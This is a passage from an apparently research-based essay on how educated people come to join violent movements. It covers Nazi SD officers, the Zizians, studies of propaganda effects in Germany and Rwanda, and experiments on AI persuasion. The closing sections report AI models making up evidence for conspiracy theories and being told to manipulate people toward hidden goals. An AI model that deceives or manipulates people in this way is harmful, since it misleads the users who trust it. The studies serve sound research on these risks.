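In September 1939 the regime combined the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the intelligence service of the SS, with the Gestapo and the criminal police in the Reich Security Main Office. The office planned the deportation of Europe's Jews and supplied most of the commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the units that shot Jews and others behind the front in Poland and the Soviet Union. Michael Wildt studied 221 of the office's leading men in *An Uncompromising Generation* (2009). About two-thirds had been to university and about a third had doctorates. Christian Ingrao followed 80 such graduates in *Believe and Destroy* (2013), among them lawyers, economists, historians and linguists.

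Martin Sandberger, one of Wildt's examples, studied law at several universities with excellent results and joined the Nazi Party and the SA in 1931, when he was 20. He became a leader of the Nazi students at Tübingen, and in March 1933 he and a friend, Erich Ehrlinger, raised the swastika flag over the university. Gustav Adolf Scheel, a student leader who had joined the SD, later recruited both of them into it. In 1941 Sandberger led a unit into Estonia, where it and its local helpers killed nearly all of the roughly 1,000 Jews who had not fled. Ehrlinger commanded another unit further south.

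Sandberger came into contact with the movement through student politics, and he joined when the party was out of power and could do little for a young lawyer's prospects. Belief best explains why he joined, though friends probably had some influence. Friendship and career together explain his move to the SD, since he followed a man he knew into a service that offered young graduates important work when the professions were overcrowded. By the time the killing began, he was already the sort of person the service wanted for it.

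Wildt thinks three things produced such men. They belonged to a generation that had been too young to fight in the First World War and felt it had to prove itself. The institution they joined refused to let law limit what it did. And the war took them to places where nobody would stop them. Wildt stresses that they moved back and forth between Berlin offices and the killing units, rather than just signing papers at a desk. Their superiors treated service in the east as a test of whether a man was fit to lead.

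Ingrao puts more weight on emotion. The graduates he studied had grown up with the war, defeat and foreign occupation, and had learned to see Germany as surrounded by enemies who wanted to destroy it. The Nazis told them that this danger was real and that they could end it. They later described the shootings as self-defence and as preparation for German settlement of the east. Calling murder defence let the SD's intellectuals go on thinking of themselves as decent, just as Asahara's educated followers could when he called it mercy.

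Other writers give belief a much smaller role. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt argued that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations for the same office, had hardly any motive beyond his own advancement. Unlike the intellectuals, Eichmann had left school without qualifications and worked as a salesman. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2014) examined the interviews he gave in Argentina before Israel caught him, and described a committed Nazi who was proud of what he had done. He had been performing for fellow Nazis in Argentina and for his judges in Jerusalem, much as the Nazis who wrote life stories changed their reasons after 1945. But the Argentine version is harder to dismiss, because it could only have hurt him.

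The defendants at the Einsatzgruppen trial in Nuremberg said they had been under orders. This would have been coercion if refusing had meant death. *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), David Kitterman's study of Germans who refused to take part in executions, found no proven case of anyone losing his life for refusing. Erwin Schulz, a police officer who commanded one of the units in Ukraine, asked to leave in August 1941 after he was ordered to shoot women and children. His superiors sent him back to Berlin, gave him a post in the main office and later promoted him.

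Schulz's career also counts against the idea that only radical acts brought promotion. Wildt's evidence suggests that such acts helped, but an officer could decline the worst of them and still be promoted. This makes belief a better explanation of why men stayed, though not a complete one. An ambitious man in the east could not have known that he would be treated as kindly as Schulz, and Schulz had already led shootings of Jewish men before he objected.

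Careerism and belief could motivate the same person. An ambitious Nazi lawyer in 1938 could be paid for work he believed in. The two motives are easiest to tell apart in men who joined before 1933, as the early Nazi students did.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small American group with a few known members, who do not use that name themselves. Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. AP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence. This is a reporter's description, and no test scores have been published to support the claim about their intelligence.

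Investigators link six deaths to the group. In 2022 a member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and at the end of that year the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025. Three days later a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont.

Nearly everything about who did what remains an allegation. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported early in 2026 that seven people were in jail in three states and that none of their cases had gone to trial. The main cases have moved slowly since then:

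- Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In September 2026 the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
- Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents. The district attorney said there was no "smoking gun" but cited shell casings, text messages and a recording, as WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports. She had earlier denied the killings in a handwritten letter.
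- LaSota faces a federal gun charge in Maryland, where she will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, who is openly hostile to the group, reports that she has pleaded not guilty and that nobody has charged her with any of the killings.

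The defence also disputes what happened in Vermont. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a motion in which the defence says that agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and had decided, before anyone fired, to remove the pair from the car by force. Until a court has heard the evidence, it is too early to say that a doctrine caused the shooting.

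Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, thinks a doctrine drew people into the Zizians, a group that came out of that community. The community formed around essays on clear thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to its various troubled groups. Most of them insisted that the beliefs came first in their groups, whereas scholars of such groups often treat beliefs as a cover for sleep deprivation, isolation and a manipulative leader.

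The belief in question concerned decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Brennan says that the Zizians held an obscure version which told them always to escalate when threatened. The argument behind such a rule usually goes something like this:

1. People make threats when they expect the other side to give in.
2. If everyone knows that you will fight back whatever it costs you, nobody gains by threatening you.
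3. This works only if you really would fight back, even when it is ruinous.
4. So you should always fight back.

Each step sounds plausible, and similar reasoning underlies nuclear deterrence, but the argument works only if the other side knows about your rule. A border agent who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's views on decision theory, so the rule can't deter him, and following it just gets people killed. Someone has to notice this flaw before acting, and a clever friend who already accepts the conclusion may not help them see it.

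Brennan blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is taking ideas seriously, which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it. The other is agency, a willingness to break rules to reach a goal. People with both habits resemble the minority Scott Alexander worried about, who act on arguments because they can't refute them. Brennan advises readers to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is. For example, if an argument has ten steps that all have to hold, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 35% chance.

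The essay offers several other explanations. Many recruits to the troubled groups were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families. They distrusted experts, but once they decided they couldn't work everything out alone, they deferred to somebody who seemed to have done so. They believed that the fate of humanity was at stake, which made small quarrels feel enormous. They spent up to ten hours at a time analysing one another's motives, and they lost touch with outsiders. Several people told Brennan that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was vanishing from the internet for a few months.

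There are so many explanations and so few members that almost any member will fit at least one. Brennan mentions a case that could help to tell the explanations apart. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If that is right, isolation by the group and marathon conversations can't explain his involvement, but persuasion by written argument might. However, the charge is unproven, and he may have had more contact than is known.

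Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask, but calls the evidence that decision theory caused the violence unequivocal. The essay also states as fact some acts that no jury has considered. Its account of the Zizians is best read as an informed guess by somebody who knew their social circles. It is more reliable on the other groups, whose former members could describe what had happened to them.

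Zajko's case shows how hard it is to assign even one event to a stage of recruitment. The Pennsylvania prosecutor says that she became estranged from her parents and involved with the group in the same year, 2022. If the estrangement came first, she already had weak ties outside the group when she became involved; otherwise, the group may have helped to cause it.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

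Hirose, Sandberger and Snyder are in the literature because of what they did, or what prosecutors say they did. Their cases, like the Nazi essays, have no comparison group, a problem the political scientist Barbara Geddes examined in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990).

Suppose 10,000 science graduates come across a movement's book and 20 of them join. A researcher interviews all 20 very carefully and finds that 12 had felt their work was pointless. That sounds like a cause. Whether it is depends on the people she didn't interview:

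| | Felt work was pointless | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| If 3,000 of the 10,000 felt this way | 12 of 3,000 joined (0.4%) | 8 of 7,000 joined (0.11%) |
| If 6,000 of the 10,000 felt this way | 12 of 6,000 joined (0.2%) | 8 of 4,000 joined (0.2%) |

In the top row, people who had the feeling joined at about three and a half times the rate of those who didn't, while in the bottom row the two rates are the same. The 20 interviews are word for word the same in both rows.

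More detail about the 20 doesn't help and may mislead, because a rich life story makes earlier events look as though they led to the crime. Many teenagers have had a thought like Hirose's in the electronics shop and gone on to ordinary careers. Similarly, most of Sandberger's nationalist friends at Tübingen did not command killing units.

Some case histories describe people who avoided this path. Brennan interviewed Mike Blume, who was lonely, depressed and unemployed when he moved into a rationalist group house, and believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He had the same vulnerability, belief and grandiose sense of the stakes as people in the troubled groups. His housemates helped him learn to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. His case doesn't prove that the people around him made the difference, but it shows that vulnerability,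 belief and grandiose stakes aren't enough to produce disaster.

Another of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists have no more abusive groups than anyone else, and that theirs just make better stories. Testing this would require counting the groups that became abusive and the groups that didn't, both in this community and in others of the same size. Nobody seems to have done so.

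## How much mass propaganda changed behaviour

Economists and political scientists have tried to estimate how much a movement's propaganda changed the behaviour of whole populations by comparing places that a message reached with similar places that it didn't. Most of the studies described here concern Nazi Germany or the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and many measure actions such as voting, joining a party, and denouncing or killing neighbours.

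### A comparison in steps

Radio suits this method because signal strength depends on where the transmitters are and which hills are in the way, which have little to do with local opinion. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength to study the election of March 1933. Hitler had become chancellor on 30 January and taken control of the radio stations, so by election day his party had been on the air for five weeks.

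Here is a simplified version of the method, with invented figures for two towns:

1. Predict from the transmitters and the terrain which town could receive the broadcasts.
2. Record the Nazi vote in both towns at the last election before the broadcasts and the first one after them.
3. Work out how much the vote changed in each town.
4. Subtract the change in the town without a signal from the change in the town with one.

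| | November 1932 | March 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with a signal | 32% | 44% | +12 points |
| Town without a signal | 35% | 43% | +8 points |

The estimated effect of the broadcasts on the Nazi vote is 4 percentage points. Comparing only the towns' March results would give 1 point, because the town with a signal had less Nazi support to begin with. Measuring only the change in that town would give 12 points, most of which came from whatever was raising the Nazi vote everywhere.

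Researchers call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the broadcasts, which nobody can check directly. Towns near transmitters might be more urban, for example, and city voters might have been moving towards the Nazis at a different rate. Adena and colleagues therefore used localities across Germany and several elections. They also found, as one would hope, that signal strength was unrelated to election results from before radio carried political news, when broadcasts couldn't have affected anyone's politics.

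### Radio for and against the Nazis

German radio changed sides during these years. Until 1929 it broadcast mostly music, talks and other cultural programmes. The government then added political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In January 1933 the Nazis took over. Adena and colleagues estimated what the Nazi vote would have been without radio in each period:

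| Election | Political slant of the radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The reversal makes these results more convincing than either would be alone. If towns with good reception had simply been more modern or less religious, that difference would have had to slow the growth of the Nazi vote in 1930 and speed it up in 1933. Terror could still explain some of the 2.9 points, because the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings before the March election, and they may have done more of this in towns with good reception.

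Even taken at face value, the estimated 2.9-point effect of radio accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.8 percentage points that the Nazi Party gained between November 1932 and March 1933. But that estimate is an average over all voters, many of whom had no radio. If a third of voters were listening, and the broadcasts affected nobody else, the effect among listeners would have been nearly 9 points, which is large for five weeks of broadcasts.

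Radio also affected actions that took more commitment than voting. Better reception made no difference to Nazi party membership before 1933 but increased it afterwards. Later in the decade, people in places with better reception sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. More Jews from those places were deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after Germans had denounced them.

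These effects depended heavily on what people already thought. Adena and colleagues measured how antisemitic a place had been before the Nazis came to power by whether its people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 and by how many had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had been strong. They backfired in places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, where better reception was associated with fewer letters and deportations.

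Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the broadcasts' effect came from persuading some listeners and putting others off. The broadcasts may also have told people who already hated Jews that nobody would punish them for acting on it, but that alone would not explain the backfiring, because it gives no one a reason to become less hostile.

### Hitler's speeches

Given Hitler's reputation as a speaker, one would expect his rallies to have had a large effect. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his speeches from 1927 to 1933 and looked at how the vote changed near them at five national elections. They had to account for the party choosing where he spoke. If it sent him to places where it was already gaining, a simple comparison would attribute to his speeches gains that would have happened anyway.

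After allowing for this, they found that the speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote. The one exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when the speeches added one to two percentage points in the areas where Hitler held rallies, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*. That campaign lasted only a month, and his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Hitler still lost, by 53% to 36.7%. According to a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert works, Hitler's charisma mattered less than economic and political conditions.

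However, this design measures only the local effect of Hitler's visits. Newspapers carried reports of his speeches to places he never went, and if those reports won votes everywhere, the comparison would miss those votes. It also can't show what he did for his party's morale. Hans Eder, the naval officer who said that Hitler's personality had swept him away, may have been right about himself, since a few hundred converts would hardly change a city's vote.

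Rallies may also have had less effect than radio because people who go to a rally are mostly supporters or at least curious, while radio also reaches people who would never have gone. In the two cases where Nazi campaigning clearly helped, the other side was nearly silent. Hindenburg stayed at home in 1932, and the Nazis controlled the radio in 1933.

### Nazi schools

Schools let the Nazi regime expose children to its propaganda for years. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined whether the effects lasted. They used the German Social Survey, which in 1996 and 2006 asked a representative sample seven questions about Jews. Sokol (2015) reported in the *Jerusalem Post* that, of all respondents, 17% thought Jews were to blame for their own fate and 21% wanted to deny them equal rights.

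Voigtländer and Voth compared Germans by year of birth, because nearly every child went to school and there were no towns without Nazi schooling to use for comparison. More than half a century later, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born before or after them. The share who gave extreme answers to many of the questions was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole, according to the abstract in Voth (2015), *Brainwashing for the long run*. Their average opinions of Jews were also more negative, so the result doesn't come only from a few fanatics.

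Old age can't easily explain this, because people born earlier were older still and less antisemitic. The effects of the war are harder to rule out. The same generation lived through bombing, defeat and often flight from their homes as children, and any of these might have affected their views. But antisemitism increased most among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. It isn't obvious why bombing would have had that effect, so these experiences are less likely to be the full explanation.

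Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably responsible, not radio or cinema. This needn't contradict the radio study, which mostly measured what people did within a few years of the broadcasts. A broadcast might have led an adult to denounce a neighbour in 1938 without affecting survey results 60 years later.

### Choirs and chess clubs

Towns differed in how closely their residents were connected, as well as in the movement's messages. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) measured these connections by counting clubs and societies in 229 German towns and cities, and compared the counts with how quickly residents joined the Nazi party. Where the number of clubs per head was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15% faster.

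An earlier version of the paper by Satyanath and colleagues reports that chess clubs, choirs and animal breeders' societies also predicted party entry, so the link wasn't limited to nationalist organisations. Party members probably recruited people they knew, as sociologists observed in small religious groups, and met more people through clubs. But clubs weren't enough by themselves, because people in towns with more clubs didn't join any faster in German states with more stable governments.

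This result can't show whether friends matter more than messages, because it is a relative increase in joining, while the radio results are changes in percentage points of the vote. Towns with many choirs may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, and they had no equivalent of the hills that blocked radio signals to help isolate the effect of choirs. Members who recruit their friends still have to tell them something, so social ties may spread the message as well as give people a reason to join without believing it.

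### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Radio was the main medium in a country with few newspapers and even fewer televisions. Politicians allied with regime hardliners had set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

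Rwanda is so hilly that one village might receive the radio station RTLM clearly while its neighbour, behind a ridge, received nothing. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with good and poor reception, using later prosecutions to measure how many people in each had taken part in the genocide. He estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence.

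Broadcasts increased militia violence both in villages that could receive the station and in neighbouring villages, and these spillovers accounted for more of the militia violence than reception did. Presumably men who had heard the radio recruited or attacked people who hadn't.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued against the popular belief that radio drove the genocide, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He made three main objections:

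- Coverage: RTLM didn't reach much of the countryside, and killing began in places that couldn't receive it.
- Timing: the most inflammatory broadcasts mostly came after most of the killing had taken place.
- Mobilisation: he interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most described other men coming to them in person and telling or forcing them to join. Few gave the radio as their reason.

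In a 2019 version of the article, Straus accepted that RTLM had some marginal and conditional effects and that it instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

His conclusion and the 10% estimate are easier to reconcile than they look, as Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* explains. Straus was asking what mainly drove the genocide, while Yanagizawa-Drott was estimating how much radio reception affected the violence on average. Radio could have caused a tenth of the violence while other factors caused the rest. The spillovers may also explain the interviews. A farmer whom a militia leader dragged out of his house would truthfully name the leader as the reason, even if the leader had acted on what he heard on the radio that morning.

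Another critic, Gordon Danning, doubts the estimate itself. He summarised his argument for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation with an interest in showing that speech does limited harm. His main objection is that good reception doesn't show that people listened. A village may have a perfect signal but hardly any radios, or its people may prefer another station, and Danning thinks what is known about Rwandans' listening habits undermines the estimate. He also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model didn't improve its predictions of violence in villages he had held back from the calculation.

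That test is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that RTLM had no effect. Violence varied enormously between villages for other reasons, so a factor that caused a tenth of it might barely improve predictions. There is strong evidence that radio wasn't the main cause, but it's still unclear whether it caused a tenth of the killing or much less.

### Are people hard to persuade?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people greatly overestimate the power of propaganda. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, starts from evolution. Put simply, his argument is:

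1. If people believed whatever others told them, liars would exploit them constantly.
2. Humans who believed everything would therefore have done badly, so people should have evolved ways of checking what they hear.
3. Experiments suggest that they do check. They compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh the arguments.
4. Mass propaganda usually comes from a stranger with an obvious interest, so it fails when it clashes with what the audience believes.
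5. When propaganda seems to work, it is mostly telling people what they were already inclined to think, or giving them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

*Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

The last step could easily become circular, since anyone who was persuaded can be called "already inclined". The German studies avoid this by measuring inclination from votes cast before the broadcasts and lessons, and they mostly support Mercier. Nazi radio worked best in places that were already antisemitic and backfired in some that weren't. Nazi schooling worked best in districts with an antisemitic past. Voth told the *Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe", according to Sokol. The weak effect of Hitler's speeches is also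 consistent with Mercier's view.

The effect of schooling is the hardest of these results for Mercier to explain. An adult can compare a claim about Jews with his existing beliefs and with the Jews he has met, but a seven-year-old has much less to compare it with. If the child normally trusts his teacher to tell him what is true, considering the source makes him more likely to believe the claim. By the time he is old enough to judge for himself, the school has supplied many of the beliefs he will judge by. So vigilance may protect people much better from a sudden change of doctrine than from a doctrine they grew up with or absorbed over years inside a group.

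"Already inclined" can also describe very different people. A man who dislikes his Jewish neighbours but leaves them alone is inclined towards antisemitism, and so is a man who reports them to the Gestapo. If a broadcast turned the first into the second, it changed his beliefs only slightly but led to his neighbours' deaths. Mercier may be right that propaganda seldom reverses anyone's convictions, but destructive movements can succeed without doing so.

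Small average effects can matter. In March 1933 the Nazis and their nationalist allies won about 52% of the vote. Without the 2.9 points that Adena and colleagues attribute to radio, they would have won about 49%, short of a majority. Perhaps this would have made no difference, since the Nazis were already jailing their opponents.

### What district averages hide

None of the comparisons between places shows whether propaganda worked on capable people. Suppose graduates are 20% of a town's voters, and radio raises the Nazi vote by 3 points. The town's result would be the same whether the broadcasts persuaded 15% of graduates and nobody else (0.2 × 15 = 3) or 3.75% of the other voters and no graduates (0.8 × 3.75 = 3).

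In early 1933 Nazi propaganda was aimed mainly at poor, uneducated workers, who seldom owned a radio. The listeners whose votes changed were therefore probably better off than the party's intended audience, and perhaps better educated. Evidence from Rwanda points the other way. Yanagizawa (2009), an early draft of the RTLM study, reported smaller effects in villages where more people could read. But literacy requires far less education than a degree, and literate villages may also have differed in wealth or access to other news.

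The schooling study comes closer because it surveyed individuals. But it measured the opinions in 1996 of people who had been children at the time, and holding an opinion is very different from joining a movement. It is also hard to learn much about the rare recruit from effects on the average voter. If a broadcast had persuaded one chemist in a district to make weapons, the election results would not have shown it. A broadcaster also can't answer an individual listener's objections, whereas a recruiter can and an AI chatbot might.

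Comparisons between audiences leave out the capable people who made the propaganda. Ferdinand Nahimana, a history professor with a doctorate from a Paris university, helped found the radio station RTLM, so its broadcasts weren't what drew him into the movement. An international tribunal later convicted him of inciting genocide.

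## Experiments on how far AI can change beliefs

In experiments with more than 20,000 people, researchers have tested how persuasive a conversation with an AI chatbot can be. In most of these experiments, a participant rates a belief from 0 to 100, chats with an AI model for a few minutes, and then rates the belief again. The researchers report the change in points.

### AI against expert persuaders

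*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text chat, typically 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI model or human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

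The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They still lost to the AI models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI:

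| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

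No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether AI's lead over humans depended on any of 14 characteristics of the person being persuaded, and found clear evidence for only two. The lead was smaller among people who already agreed with the proposal and among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). The second result doesn't establish that knowledgeable people are harder to persuade, because AI's lead would also shrink if humans persuaded them more.

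### Why quantity seems to matter

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to improve the debaters by giving them eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

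The researchers then limited the AI to a human pace, with replies of about 55 words sent after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Most of its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say in a quarter of an hour.

Two other findings support this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The restriction also lowered two of participants' ratings by about 12 points each: how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much.

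However, the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The number of claims can't fully explain the results. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a claim is more persuasive when a person has chosen it carefully.

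The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false ones. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds to check each, so even a very able person has to take most of them on trust.

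The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is good evidence that AI's advantage isn't limited to changing opinions. But canvassers usually rely on their voices and faces as well as their words, and few people need much persuading that helping children is good.

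### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A movement may need its recruits to believe things that are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can promote such beliefs as well as it can correct them. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

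The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Large changes were more common toward the truth, with 16% of participants moving at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar average effects, so any safeguards it had made little difference.

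In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief (11.0 points), but arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model didn't really make the case for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did make the case, it was still 64% as effective as before. It could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, like the meditation organiser who describes only the people whom meditation helped.

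The third study's main weakness is that the researchers compared its results with those of their earlier studies instead of randomly assigning people to a truthful or an unrestricted AI. Its participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the second study. The drop is large enough that the instruction probably had an effect, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

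The fourth study used newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Told to argue for the theory, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Average change in belief | Share of supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can build a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories on request. Of the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, although the difference between Claude and Grok could be due to chance.

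Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. So people who had privately become more convinced were not much more willing to say so in public, and joining a movement usually requires far more than a post.

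The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After an AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came within minutes, and the second AI had the full transcript of what the first had written. A recruit's friends rarely know exactly what the recruiter told her, and they may hear about it months later. The researchers owed participants this correction, but it prevented them from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

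Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies to see whose beliefs were easiest to change, counting changes in either direction. Participants who trusted AI changed their beliefs more easily, while frequent users were more resistant. More-educated participants were also slightly more resistant, by 1.6 points, the direction McGuire's model predicts for messages that everyone can follow. This is the most direct evidence so far on education and AI persuasion, but it is weak because the result only just reached statistical significance and the researchers examined many characteristics. Even in the most resistant quarter of participants, the AI's effects in the two directions added up to an estimated 17.5 points, so a degree probably offers little protection.

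### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

Akbulut and her co-authors at Google DeepMind studied whether manipulation works, rather than persuasion in general. They measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to it (its efficacy).

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups chatted with their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing that it had a goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one group, while with the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards that were just as one-sided.

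Afterwards participants could give up part of a bonus for a campaign group, an investment or a supplement trial, all of which the researchers had invented. These are the results for the two AI groups compared with the cards:

| Topic | Beliefs | Action without payment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI more effective | More willing to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Investment | AI more effective | No clear difference in seeking advice | More willing to invest the bonus |
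| Health supplements | Mixed | No clear difference in seeking advice | No clear difference |

On health, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. The ranking of topics therefore depends partly on what the researchers compared the AI with.

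Results also varied by country, with those in India differing from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit to action than the others, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often, so changes in belief evidently do not reliably predict who will act.

The model used manipulative tactics more often when it was instructed to. The researchers measured this only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. The manipulative version did better on one of the two belief measures for investment and one for health, but it had no clear advantage in getting people to act or spend money.

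One reason may be that some tactics put people off. People changed their beliefs and actions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more when it disparaged outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, though, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Another possible reason is that both versions made a one-sided case at length. If persuasion depends mostly on the quantity of information, adding manipulative tactics might make little difference. Either way, developers who set risk thresholds need to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

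### How long the effects last

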